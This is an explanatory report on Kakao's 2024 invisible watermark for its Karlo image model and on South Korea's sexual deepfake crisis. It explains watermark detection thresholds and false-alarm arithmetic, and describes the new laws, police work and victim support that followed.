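# Kakao's Watermarking of AI-Generated Images and South Korea's 2024 Deepfake Crisis

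## What Kakao announced in March 2024

In March 2024 the South Korean internet company Kakao introduced an invisible watermark for images from Karlo, its AI image model. The watermark's stated purpose was to keep false material out of the general election on 10 April, four weeks later. Korean platforms were preparing for deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings made or altered with AI so that they appear to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Sexual deepfakes became a national scandal in August, about five months after Kakao introduced the watermark, so the watermark was not a response to that scandal.

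### Kakao and Karlo

Kakao's best-known product is KakaoTalk, a messaging app that nearly everyone in South Korea uses. Kakao's *ESG Report 2023* (2024) lists the app's monthly users in December 2023 as 48.45 million in Korea, a country of roughly 52 million people, and 53.57 million worldwide. Kakao also ran the web portal Daum, where many Koreans search and read the news.

Karlo, a model that generates images from written descriptions, came from Kakao Brain, an AI subsidiary established in 2017, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Reviews Merger with AI Development Subsidiary KakaoBrain*. Version 1.0 came out on 1 December 2022, and Choi reported in *Kakao Brain Unveils AI Artist 'Karlo 1.0' Model* that it was trained on 120 million text-image pairs. Kakao Brain put this version on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so outsiders could download it and run it themselves. Features that Kakao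 later added to its own services could not affect those copies.

Version 2.0 followed on 10 July 2023. It was trained on about 300 million pairs according to Asia Business Daily's *Photorealistic Images in Just 3 Seconds... Kakao Unveils AI Artist 'Karlo 2.0'*, or 290 million according to a Kakao press release that November (Kakao, 2023). It could make a near-photographic picture in about three seconds, at up to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.

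By early 2024, people could generate images with Karlo in three ways. On the Karlo.ai website, visitors typed a description and received up to eight images, as Platum's *Kakao Brain Releases ‘Kalo’ Web Services on the basis of Kalo 2.0* explained, and could then replace part of an image or extend it past its edges. Programmers could use an API to request images from their own software. The third way was Karlo AI Profile, a KakaoTalk channel that opened on 24 November 2023. Customers uploaded one to ten photos of a face, picked a theme, paid 990 won (about 75 US cents) and received ten portraits within five minutes. One of the first themes showed the customer presenting the nine o'clock news, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Profile Images in an Instant… KakaoTalk Channel ‘Kallo AI Profile’*. Of the three services, only AI Profile was meant specifically to put a real person's face into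 a scene that never happened. That comes close to the definition of a deepfake, although most customers were presumably uploading their own faces.

### Three ways of marking AI content

A visible label is a logo, caption or notice that tells the viewer directly that AI made the content. Viewers can read it without any equipment, but anyone can crop it off or paint over it. The label may also appear beside the content instead of on it. For instance, developers who used the Karlo API had to tell their customers that AI made the content with the words "Powered by Karlo". Kakao's *Brand guide* allowed them to put these words in the product's interface, in promotional material or in the app store description, so images shared outside the app did not have to carry them.

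An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. People cannot see it, but matching software, called a detector, can read it. Someone without the detector cannot tell that the watermark is there.

The remaining method is a signed provenance record. The software that makes or edits a file attaches a record of where the content came from and what happened to it afterwards, and signs it cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. C2PA is the main technical standard for these records. They can hold much more information than a watermark, but they are stored alongside the image's pixels, so a screenshot doesn't keep them.

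Korean reporting often uses "watermark" for more than one of these. Asia Business Daily's *[News Terms] "Stop Fake News"... 'AI Watermark'* defined an AI watermark as a logo or text embedded in an image or document, which would include a plain visible label. Every account of the Karlo announcement, however, specifies an invisible watermark. Companies can also combine the methods. When Kakao (2026) agreed to use Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, SynthID, for its newer Kanana models, it was already putting a visible Kanana logo on their videos.

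### The announcement

Most of what is known about the Karlo watermark comes from *Kakao Introduces Watermark on AI-Generated Images Ahead of General Election*, a short Asia Business Daily news item of 13 March 2024 that relied on unnamed "industry sources". It reported that Kakao had introduced the watermark in Karlo for general users, that it was already working in Karlo AI Profile, and that Kakao planned to add it to Karlo.ai before the end of the month. The article also said the watermark remains intact even if users edit the image, but did not specify which edits or who had tried them.

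Kakao announced the watermark alongside several other measures. News articles that media outlets had generated with AI would carry a line at the top saying they were "written by an automatic generation algorithm". Users who reported false or manipulated content would go directly to the election commission's reporting centre. Kakao would delete deepfake videos, and still images from them, from public areas of its services. This rule did not cover private conversations, which are the main use of a messaging app. On Daum, Kakao put up banners linking to the forms for reporting false or defamatory posts, along with collections of corrections and of articles judged unfair.

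Two days later, the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body that includes Kakao and its competitors Naver and SK Communications, issued a statement. A KISO committee on new technology had met to compare member companies' responses to deepfakes, with the April election particularly in mind. According to KISO (2024), Kakao had introduced technology that attaches an invisible watermark to Karlo and had placed a notice on machine-written news. KISO gives the notice as "This article was generated by AI", which differs from the newspaper's wording. Kakao was also planning a campaign, with banners on keyword searches, to explain how to report a deepfake.

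KISO's statement is the firmer source because it is an on-the-record document from a named organisation about one of its own members, and it followed a meeting at which the members had described their measures. KISO was passing on what Kakao had told it, so the statement is not an independent check, but it establishes that Kakao introduced an invisible watermark for Karlo before the election.

KISO did not name a Karlo service, give a date for Karlo.ai or say that the watermark survives editing. Those details come only from the newspaper's unnamed sources. They may well be right, since they are specific and nothing contradicts them, but the claim about editing deserves more caution than the rest because it is the kind of claim companies like to make about new products.

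The two accounts also leave it unclear whether the watermark covered pictures made through the API. KISO referred to the model as a whole, which could mean every picture Karlo made, while the newspaper listed only AI Profile and the website. Kakao had upgraded the API to version 2.1 on 22 February, three weeks before the announcement. The API's technical guide, Kakao's *REST API*, lists the options open to developers, including the picture's size and format, the number of copies, and a check for sexual content that was off by default. It does not mention a watermark. Kakao could have added one without telling developers, so the omission does not prove that API pictures were unmarked, but it gives no reason to assume that they were marked.

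KISO said Kakao's measures were meant to help users easily recognise AI-made works for themselves. The notice on news articles does this, but users need a detector to find an invisible watermark, and neither KISO nor the newspaper mentioned one.

### The election

The pressure on the platforms came from an amendment to the Public Official Election Act, which a special parliamentary committee passed in December 2023 and which took effect on 29 January 2024. According to The Korea Times' *April 10 elections under threat from AI deepfake manipulation*, anyone who distributes or shows a deepfake campaign video in the 90 days before an election risks up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $37,000). For the 10 April election, that period had begun on 11 January, before the ban took effect.

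In the first 19 days of the ban, from 29 January to 16 February, the National Election Commission found 129 pieces of election content that used deepfake technology and judged all of them violations. Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*, cites an interior ministry total of 388 illegal items for the whole election. If both figures cover the same kind of material, about a third of the cases fell in those 19 days. The ministry's figure for the 2025 presidential election was 10,510.

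Judging by the examples that worried people at the time, a watermark on Karlo could not have done much about election deepfakes. In 2022 a manipulated video had shown President Yoon Suk Yeol endorsing a candidate for head of Namhae County, and before the 2024 vote a deepfake on YouTube showed the ruling party's interim leader, Han Dong-hoon, comparing liberals to gangsters. Both were videos, and Karlo made only still images. Stills were a danger too. Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, told The Korea Times that anyone could make a deepfake image with a mobile app in about ten minutes. But someone who set out to deceive voters had no reason to choose an app that added a watermark. The reporting route and the deletions applied to deepfakes made with any tool, and they were probably the more useful part of the package for the election.

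For the local elections of June 2026, South Korea's interior ministry and the National Forensic Service developed a model that checks videos for traces of manipulation. Unlike watermarking, this method does not depend on anyone having marked the video. The ministry puts the model's accuracy at about 92%, according to Ahn.

### After the election

Labelling stayed on the agenda after the election. On 21 May 2024 the Ministry of Science and ICT presented the Cabinet with a plan to make watermarks on AI-generated content compulsory, still citing fake news as the reason. The sexual deepfake scandal broke in August, five months after Kakao introduced the Karlo watermark and three months after the ministry presented its plan.

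Kakao is not known to have linked the Karlo watermark to the scandal. The closest it came was in the group's technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서*, published in December 2024. The report lists the year's nine issues of a company newsletter on tech ethics, and one of them, about Karlo, is tagged "deepfake" and "watermark". That issue is the third-oldest, so it most likely appeared in the spring, before the scandal. Elsewhere in the report, Kakao mentions deepfakes in connection with a new clause on "user autonomy", which it added to its AI guidelines after August. When Kakao announced its use of SynthID in May 2026, it named deepfakes and misinformation among the things the technology could counter, but did not mention Karlo's watermark.

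Karlo did not last through 2024. On 2 May, three weeks after the election, Kakao's board approved the transfer of Kakao Brain's language and image models, including Karlo, to the parent company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao and Kakao Brain Merge Organizations to Accelerate AI Development*. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Kakao to absorb AI subsidiary Kakao Brain* reported that only the healthcare business would stay behind. The AI development team moved in June. In late August, just as the scandal was breaking, Lee (2024) reported in *Kakao to merge dk techin and Kakao Brain* that the rest of Kakao Brain was due to merge with DK Techin, an IT services subsidiary, on 1 October.

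The API closed on 30 September 2024, the day before that merger. Kakao announced the date in a short notice to developers, without giving a reason, and told them to update their services to stop using Karlo. The notice covered only the API. No closing date has been found for Karlo.ai or Karlo AI Profile.

There is also no record that Karlo.ai received the watermark, in March 2024 or later. Kakao (2024) updated the Karlo platform's terms of use on 3 June, which suggests that the service was still running more than two months after the promised date and that Kakao had time to add the watermark. Karlo AI Profile is therefore the only service known to have carried it, and the only evidence for that is the news item of 13 March.

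## How an invisible watermark works and what Karlo's could show

Kakao published almost no technical detail about Karlo's watermark. But researchers at other companies have described theirs at length, and one can infer from their papers what a watermark like Karlo's could have done and what an outsider would need to know to judge it.

### Writing and reading the mark

A program called an encoder adds an invisible watermark to a picture by changing its pixels very slightly, in a pattern that represents a string of bits (zeros and ones). When people share the picture, their phones and apps shrink, compress or crop it. To check a copy for the watermark, someone runs it through a detector, which reads a string of bits from the pixels and compares it with the one the encoder would have written.

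The encoder and the detector are usually neural networks that developers train together. *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair built at Microsoft. The encoder computes a faint pattern at low resolution, enlarges it to the picture's full size and adds it to the pixels. Xu and colleagues trained the pair on 100,000 pictures from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. They first taught the detector to recover the watermark's bits, then pushed the encoder to make its pattern fainter. In the last stage, they also damaged the marked pictures with compression, blur, rotation, cropping and ten other edits before the detector read them. Every 200 training steps, they identified the two edits that caused the most misread bits and concentrated on those.

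Because of this training, a mark can survive editing, but a detector may still fail on an edit that its developers left out of it. In *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its SynthID image watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found that earlier research had often overlooked simple changes such as small rotations and mirror flips.

SynthID adds its watermark after the model has generated the image. Other systems add the watermark during generation, which can preserve image quality but ties the watermark to one model. Google wanted a single watermark for all its current and future models, so it kept watermarking separate from generation. This separation also lets other companies add SynthID to images from their own models, as Kakao later did.

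The hidden string can be either a flag, identical in every picture, or a message. The longer version of InvisMark holds 256 bits, made up of a 128-bit identifier and error-correction bits. The identifier points to a database entry, so a platform can look up a picture's signed C2PA record even after the file has lost the record.

A stronger pattern is easier to read but also easier to see, and a longer string makes the two harder to balance. Gowal and colleagues tested whether a mark was invisible by showing coworkers the original and marked pictures side by side, because they did not trust automatic measures of picture quality to settle the question. They aimed for a version in which people picked out the marked picture only about half the time, as they would by guessing. The mark was harder to hide in black-and-white photographs, logos and pictures with large areas of one colour. Xu and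 colleagues also found that their mark occasionally showed as a faint blemish in a clear blue sky.

### The threshold and false alarms

Editing corrupts some of the bits. A detector that required a perfect match would miss many edited copies, so developers set a threshold and treat a picture as marked when at least k of its n bits match the expected string.

They cannot set the threshold as low as they like, because the detector returns a string for every picture, marked or not. For an unmarked picture each bit is like a coin toss and matches half the time. Now and then enough of them will match by luck. The chance of such a false alarm is the binomial probability of at least k heads in n tosses:

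P(false alarm) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. The top line counts all the strings that match in at least k places, and 2ⁿ is the number of possible strings.

Kakao has not disclosed the figures for Karlo's watermark, but suppose, for illustration, that a mark has 100 bits and the threshold is 75 matches. The chance of a false alarm is then about 2.8 in 10 million, so a service that checked a billion unmarked images would wrongly flag about 280.

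The table below compares different thresholds for the same 100-bit mark. The last two columns give the share of marked pictures the detector would catch if it had an 80% or 70% chance of reading each bit correctly after editing.

| Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked images | Marked images caught, 80% of bits correct | Marked images caught, 70% of bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
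| 80 | fewer than 1 | 56% | 2% |
| 75 | 280 | 91% | 16% |
| 70 | 39,000 | 99% | 55% |
| 65 | 1.8 million | over 99.9% | 88% |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 65 catches most of the heavily edited pictures but multiplies the false alarms by more than 6,000. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after an alarm, because a label that a user can dispute is much less serious than an accusation that a candidate's genuine photograph is fake. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024) gives the same example, with a threshold of 70 and 80% of bits correct, and also calculates 99% detection. Its false-alarm rate, 1.6 in 100,000, is lower than the table's 3.9 in 100,000 because it counts only pictures with more than 70 matches.

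A longer watermark can lose a larger share of its bits and still be detected. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) calculates that keeping false alarms below one in 10,000 requires matching 27 bits of a 32-bit mark, or 84%, but only 67 bits of a 96-bit mark, or 70%.

This arithmetic assumes that the coin tosses are fair and independent, but the bits that real detectors read do not always behave that way. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that researchers used WavMark, an audio watermark, to read bits from 10,000 genuine speech samples and concluded that the theoretical guarantee did not hold in practice. Gowal and colleagues therefore measure false alarms on large collections of unmarked pictures instead of relying on the formula.

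Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many unmarked images, though. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a tester would have to run a detector on 3,688 independent unmarked items without a single false alarm to put its rate below one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, confirming the rate of 2.8 in 10 million would take about 13 million pictures. A company with a large image service could run that test, but an outside critic probably could not, even with access to the detector.

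### How well published systems hold up

Xu and colleagues tested the 256-bit version of InvisMark on 900 DALL·E 3 pictures and 900 high-resolution pictures from a standard research collection. Across the 14 edits, the lowest average share of bits read correctly was 97.7%, for compressed DALL·E 3 pictures. Only about two-thirds of the 256 bits need to match for a false-alarm rate as low as the one in the example, so the detector could misread many more bits and still recognize the mark.

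Recovering the whole identifier is harder, because every bit must be correct after error correction. The detector recovered it from 92.7% of the compressed DALL·E 3 pictures and from at least 95% of the pictures in every other test. These results are for moderate edits, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees, and do not apply to harsher ones.

Their comparison with older watermarks, using 100-bit marks, is more useful for judging claims like Kakao's. On the DALL·E 3 pictures, StegaStamp kept 99.8% of its bits after compression but only 50.7% after the picture was flipped, which is no better than guessing. TrustMark kept 99.8% after the flip but only 65.1% after the testers added random noise. At that level, a threshold of 75 matching bits would miss nearly every marked picture. Xu and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own product, and they had to retrain StegaStamp themselves, so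 the exact figures deserve some caution. But it is plausible that each mark survives some edits and fails under others, so a developer could truthfully advertise either one as surviving editing.

SynthID has had far more use. Gowal and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames with it. They benchmarked SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partner companies, against other published methods. They set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and counted how many marked images each one missed, averaged over many kinds of edit. SynthID-O missed the fewest and also left the fewest visible flaws. Google was testing its own product, but the method was fair in one respect that earlier papers had neglected, since each detector kept a single threshold for all edits, as it would have to in real use. The 0.1% rate suits a benchmark better than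 a public service, because it would produce a million false alarms in a billion unmarked images.

Marks can still be lost in ordinary handling or removed on purpose. *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'...보안 판 새로 짜야* (박, 2026) reports that independent tests found cases of SynthID's mark disappearing too.

### What a missing mark means

When a detector with a strict threshold finds a mark, that is good evidence that the picture passed through a particular company's tool, but the picture need not be deceptive. For example, a customer might buy a Karlo portrait of herself at a news desk, which would carry the mark without harming anyone. The evidence can also mislead, because someone may copy a mark onto a picture that never had one. Xu and colleagues consider this a worse threat than removing a mark, and propose storing a fingerprint of the original picture so that a checker can notice if the marked picture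 doesn't match it.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence. The picture may be a real photograph, or it may come from one of the many AI tools that add no mark or from a tool whose mark this detector cannot read. It may also have had a mark and lost it.

Suppose that 1,000 fake pictures of politicians are circulating and that 50 of them came from a model with a watermark. If the detector catches 45 of the 50, a good rate by the standards of the table above, it still finds no watermark in the other 955 fakes. A newspaper that took the lack of a detected watermark as proof of authenticity would accept all 955 as real. These numbers are invented, but if anything they overstate the share of watermarked fakes, because people who want to deceive can choose a tool that doesn't add a watermark.

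### What Kakao disclosed about Karlo's mark

Kakao does not appear to have published how Karlo's watermark works, the length of the hidden string, a false-alarm rate or any test results. It also does not appear to have offered the public a detector. KISO's March 2024 statement describes the technology only as an invisible watermark. If Kakao explained more, it probably did so in a newsletter issue titled roughly "Karlo, more responsible and more convenient", which it lists in its 2024 ethics report.

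Asia Business Daily, citing industry sources, reported that the mark stays intact when users edit a picture. This could well be true of many edits, since systems that already existed in 2024 could survive them. But StegaStamp's results show how vague the claim is. To make it testable, Kakao would have had to name the edits and their strength, give the share of marked pictures that its detector still caught after each one, and state how often it flagged unmarked pictures.

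Kakao may have had a good reason to keep the detector private, because unlimited access helps people who want to defeat a watermark. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries as one defence. A company with a private detector can still check pictures on request, for instance for journalists or the election commission, but there is no sign that Kakao offered this. Kakao could presumably have confirmed privately that a disputed portrait came from Karlo AI Profile. Whether it could also have traced the portrait to a customer depends on what the hidden string contained, which Kakao has not disclosed.

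### Where Karlo pictures came from

Whether a picture carried the watermark also depended on how someone had obtained the picture, since Karlo AI Profile is the only service known to have applied the watermark.

Kakao's technical guide did not mention its watermark rules for pictures made through the API. The *Karlo Operating Policy* barred developers from removing, modifying or rearranging the watermarks that Karlo's images included by default, unless Kakao explicitly consented. Separate content guidelines told developers that the Karlo watermark "should be prominently displayed". An invisible signal can't be prominently displayed, so API pictures almost certainly carried a visible mark by default. It is unknown whether they also carried the invisible one.

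The ban on removing the label was also only a contract term. Kakao reserved the right to monitor developers and suspend those who broke the rules, but it had no such power over people who received pictures from a developer's customers.

Kakao also could not watermark images that people made with copies of Karlo 1.0 downloaded from GitHub. Its detector could therefore have found no watermark in an image that Karlo had generated.

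### SynthID in Kanana

Outsiders can check Kakao's later watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. Under the agreement Kakao announced on 20 May 2026, it would add SynthID to its image model Kanana-Kollage and its video model Kanana-Kinema from the second half of the year. Kakao chose to begin with Kanana Template, a KakaoTalk feature that uses Kanana-Kinema to turn pictures exchanged in the app into short videos. Many of those pictures presumably show real people, so the feature raises much the same concern as Karlo AI Profile did.

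Videos from Kanana Template already showed the Kanana logo by default. Kakao wanted SynthID to identify videos that someone had edited, and presented it as going beyond what South Korea's new AI Basic Act required.

Kakao added SynthID to Kanana Template in September 2026, according to 박 (2026), *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*, a report from Kakao's developer conference on 13 October. The report does not mention the image model Kanana-Kollage, and Kakao does not appear to have announced yet that the model's pictures carry the watermark.

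Google opened its detector to everyone a few weeks after the September launch. On 7 October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone website for checking content from Google and its partners. Until then, only selected testers could use the dedicated detector, and other people had to go through Google's Gemini assistant or OpenAI's website, as *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) explained. The new site accepts pictures, video and audio, and recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. Someone who receives a suspicious video on KakaoTalk can now upload it to check for the mark without asking Kakao.

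The site is built for checking one file at a time. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google bars bulk queries, so a platform could not use the site to screen everything its users post. Kakao may have its own way to do this, since the agreement covers detection as well as watermarking, but it has not announced any such screening.

The site checks only for SynthID, which Kakao adopted two years after adding its own undisclosed watermark to Karlo AI Profile. People who still have a Karlo portrait from 2024 therefore cannot use the site to check whether the picture was watermarked.

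## The sexual deepfake crisis of 2024 and the state's response

### What came to light in August

Kakao introduced the Karlo watermark with an election in mind, but the scandal that broke five months later involved sexual deepfakes of private individuals, mostly women and girls whom the makers knew. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* dates the start of the scandal to 19 August 2024, when a series of cases at universities became public.

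The fakes circulated on Telegram, a foreign messaging app with closed group chats. Ko Narin, a reporter at the Hankyoreh newspaper, found dozens of groups whose members uploaded photos of women they knew and used AI software to turn them into pornographic images within seconds. Some rooms were for a particular high school or middle school, and a student who appeared in many of the fakes might have a room devoted to her. The rooms were commonly called "humiliation rooms", according to The Star's *Inside the deepfake porn crisis engulfing Korean schools* (2024). Daum's *Police investigate deepfake porn at schools nationwide* reported that members also posted photos of teachers and of their own sisters and aunts. The Korea Times (2024) described a room of over 900 participants where people traded deepfakes of female soldiers, whom they called "munitions".

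In late August, accounts on X posted a list of schools with alleged victims. Nobody formally verified such lists, but many girls and women took their photos off social media, ABC News reported. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a public foundation in Gyeonggi Province, cites the Education Ministry's firmer count of 434 reports from schools between January and 6 September 2024. The reports involved 617 victims, including 588 students and 27 teachers.

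South Koreans had seen Telegram used for sexual abuse before. In the Nth Room case of 2018 to 2020, men blackmailed women and girls into making sexual recordings of themselves and sold the recordings in Telegram rooms. There were at least 103 victims, 26 of them minors. By 2024 an offender needed only a photograph to make a sexual deepfake and no longer had to contact or threaten the victim, who might never find out.

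Police recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021 and 297 in the first seven months of 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Police Agency*. The 2024 figure had reached 964 by 25 October, and The Korea Times (2024) noted that more than half of those reports came after police began a crackdown in late August. Much of the increase therefore reflects victims coming forward, perhaps about deepfakes made months earlier.

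Most of the suspects were teenagers. Police caught 573 people between January and November 2024, of whom 463 were teenagers, including 94 under 14 who were too young for criminal punishment, according to Asia Economy's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. Asia Economy's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes* reported that in the crackdown, which ran until the end of March 2025, police caught 963 suspects, 669 of them teenagers, but detained only 59.

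### From a photograph to a police inquiry

*어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (김 and 안, 2026) retells a case that the Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea had published. Someone made a sexual deepfake from an everyday photo that a person called A had posted on social media, and shared the deepfake in a Telegram room. A friend saw it and told A, who asked the national victims' centre for help. The centre obtained the image through the room's address, put A in touch with investigators and kept watching for new copies.

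The report does not identify the tool, but suppose it came from a law-abiding company that put an invisible watermark on every picture its model made.

The watermark could not have protected the original photo, which was taken with a camera. Keeping photos private does not always help either. The Daily Star's *Deepfake porn crisis batters South Korea schools* describes schoolboys stealing selfies from private Instagram accounts.

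When someone asks the tool for a sexual picture of a real person, the useful safeguard is to refuse. A watermark matters only if the tool makes the picture anyway, because the picture then carries a trace of its origin.

The watermark would probably have no effect in the chat room. The members know the pictures are fake, since they asked for them, and the humiliation does not depend on anyone being fooled. The app's operator could scan uploads for the watermark, but it would need the detector and have to inspect private conversations.

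People usually discover these images by recognising a face. A already knew that the picture was fake. A victim with access to a detector could still use it to help convince a school, an employer or a relative who believed the picture was real.

Many victims most want the images removed. In an Education Ministry survey of students cited by 백 and 박, 85% named deletion as a form of help victims need. The content regulator first asks a site to take the material down. If the site is abroad and does nothing, the regulator can tell Korean internet providers to block it. Neither step requires proof that AI made the picture. A watermark could help a platform spot further copies, but so could comparing images with the reported picture, which works whatever tool made the fake.

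The watermark would be most useful in police investigations. 김 and 안 quote Lee Eun-eui, a lawyer who represents victims of sexual crimes, as saying that police can rarely start investigating on suspicion alone and that victims carry much of the burden of collecting clues. Police could use a watermark to identify which company's tool made the picture. If that company keeps records, they could then ask it who made the picture and when. They could not use the watermark to find out who passed the picture on.

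### Was Karlo among the tools?

There is no known evidence that anyone used Karlo for the 2024 fakes. The coverage describes other kinds of tools, such as the paid and free bots in a Telegram room that, according to The Korea Times, immediately turned a photo into a fake nude. Some buyers hired a person instead. *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026) reports that police arrested a man in his twenties who had advertised on social media since 2023 that he would make deepfakes of people's acquaintances, and that they also caught 112 of his customers, all men.

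This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because police rarely announce which program made a fake and in 2024 may often not have known. The capabilities of Karlo's services matter more. Karlo AI Profile, the only service known to have added the invisible watermark, made portraits in set themes, so it was badly suited to pornography. The more likely routes to abuse were the API, where the check for sexual content was off by default, and the downloadable copies of Karlo 1.0. Neither is known to have added the invisible watermark.

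Karlo's watermark could hardly have helped in the crisis because, as far as anyone knows, the bots' fakes did not come from Kakao's model.

The case for watermarks in general is stronger, because people do misuse mainstream tools. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and the news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members had used tools such as Microsoft Designer. Two years later, X users were getting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos.

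The age and attitude of Korean suspects strengthen this case. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports that Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young suspects seemed to regard the fakes as entertainment to share with friends. A teenager who doesn't consider this a crime is unlikely to choose a tool because it lacks a watermark. If the easiest tool were a mainstream Korean app, police could use the watermark to identify a company within reach of a Korean warrant. Kakao charged for its AI Profile portraits, so it presumably also had payment records. In 2024, however, the easiest tool was often a bot in the same app where people shared the fakes.

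### The new offences

South Korea already had a law against sexual deepfakes. Cho reported in *Maximum 7 Years Imprisonment for Commercial Deepfake Pornographic Composites* that a March 2020 amendment set a maximum of five years in prison for making or distributing them, or seven if done for profit. But prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute the fake, and people who only watched or kept it committed no offence under that provision.

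The National Assembly closed these gaps on 26 September 2024, about five weeks after the scandal broke. The Cabinet approved the amendment on 10 October, and the official text of the sexual crimes act, which Ministry of Justice (2024) lists as Act No. 20459, bears the promulgation date of 16 October. The main changes were these:

- **Possession and viewing:** Anyone who possesses, buys, stores or views a sexual deepfake now risks a prison term of up to three years or a fine that can reach 30 million won (about $22,000), according to Daum's *Cabinet approves bill revision to punish possessing, watching deepfake porn* (2024).
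- **Making without intent to distribute:** Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker meant to share the fake.
- **Higher maximum sentence:** The general maximum for making sexual deepfakes rose from five years in prison to the seven that The Straits Times' *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026) reports.

Labelling a sexual deepfake "made with AI" would presumably make it no less illegal, because the offence does not require deceiving the viewer. In a judgment of 30 April 2026, the Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) quoted a possession charge about recordings of a person's face, body or voice. The charge depends on the person's lack of consent and on whether the material could arouse sexual desire or shame.

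백 and 박 point to two cases that they believe the law still misses. In one, an offender posts a victim's ordinary photo and personal details beside a sex video of someone else, altering neither, so that viewers take the woman in the video for the victim. In the other, a generator produces a sexual likeness of a real person without editing an original photo or video. Image models make this second kind of fake increasingly easy to produce, and a watermark added by the model could at least help show how it was made.

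### Undercover policing and the November package

On 6 November 2024 the government published a joint plan from several ministries, covering punishment, the duties of platforms, help for victims and education. According to *韩媒:打击“深度伪造”性犯罪事件,韩国政府扩大卧底调查* (刘, 2024), which drew on Korean media, platforms would have to delete illegal material within 24 hours of a request from the regulator, and could block suspected deepfakes before the regulator reviewed them. The government also planned to use AI to search for fakes online.

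Until then, police could investigate deepfake sex crimes undercover only if the victims were children or teenagers, according to Daum's *Gov't to expand undercover investigations of deepfake sex crimes*. This excluded cases involving the university students and soldiers at the centre of the scandal. On 14 November, the Assembly voted 272 out of 273 to extend the power to cases with adult victims, Daum's *Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted* (2024) reported.

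Police have since made heavy use of undercover work. 김 reports 879 operations and 877 arrests between 17 November 2025 and 31 October 2026, with operations up about 243% on the year before. These figures cover all online sex crimes, not only deepfakes. In one case, Busan police got a court's permission in December 2025 to use false identities in a Telegram room where people shared sexual fakes. Segye Ilbo's *‘AI 성착취물 유포’ 현직 경찰관 구속* (2026) reported that the suspects included a serving Seoul police officer. The officer had allegedly made nude fakes of an acquaintance and kept about 5,600 illegal videos and images.

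This method works on closed chat rooms whether or not the images are watermarked, so it suits the 2024 rooms better than a watermark does.

### Telegram and other foreign platforms

On 2 September 2024 police said they had opened a preliminary inquiry into whether Telegram was aiding the crimes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police launch internal probe into Telegram* (2024) reported that Woo Jong-soo, head of the National Office of Investigation, acknowledged the company's long record of "non-cooperation with various countries, including Korea". Lee's *South Korean police launch preliminary probe into Telegram* (2024) reported that Korean investigators hoped to work with Interpol and France. French police had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August.

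Within two days, the regulator reported that Telegram had apologised for "miscommunication" and removed 25 videos at its request, according to DW's *South Korea* (2024). ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* reported that Telegram later promised a zero-tolerance policy on illegal deepfakes. This was a real concession from a company that had long ignored such requests, but 25 videos were very few compared with the more than 23,000 items the regulator counted that year.

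Getting foreign companies to cooperate remains difficult. Police data presented at the August 2026 forum, hosted by Amnesty International Korea, showed 26,697 requests for information to foreign messaging services and platforms and about 15,466 answers, or 58%. The Korea Times does not give a separate figure for Telegram. Kim Byung-joon, who leads a team at the regulator working to stop the spread of such material, told the forum that overseas sites rarely comply with removal requests. When a site is blocked in Korea, the original material stays online.

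Cho Seung-no urged South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty under which countries help each other obtain electronic evidence. The Council of Europe invited South Korea to join in 2023, but the country has not done so.

### What victims' groups and critics said

At a protest in Seoul on 30 August 2024, activists held posters that read "Repeated deepfake sex crimes, the state is an accomplice too" (OPB, *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, 2024). Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, later told the Amnesty forum that the law was "always running behind" crimes that exploit new technology.

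The state's help for victims has drawn more praise. The national centre and its 17 regional hubs offer counselling and legal advice, collect evidence and ask sites to delete images. In 2025 the centre removed 318,000 videos and photos of all kinds, including hidden-camera footage, for 10,600 people. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told AFP that South Korea was "leading the way" in support for victims, The Straits Times reported. In the same article, Kim Yeo-jin of the non-profit Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center argued that "no amount of removal efforts will be enough" without greater gender equality and better teaching about it in schools.

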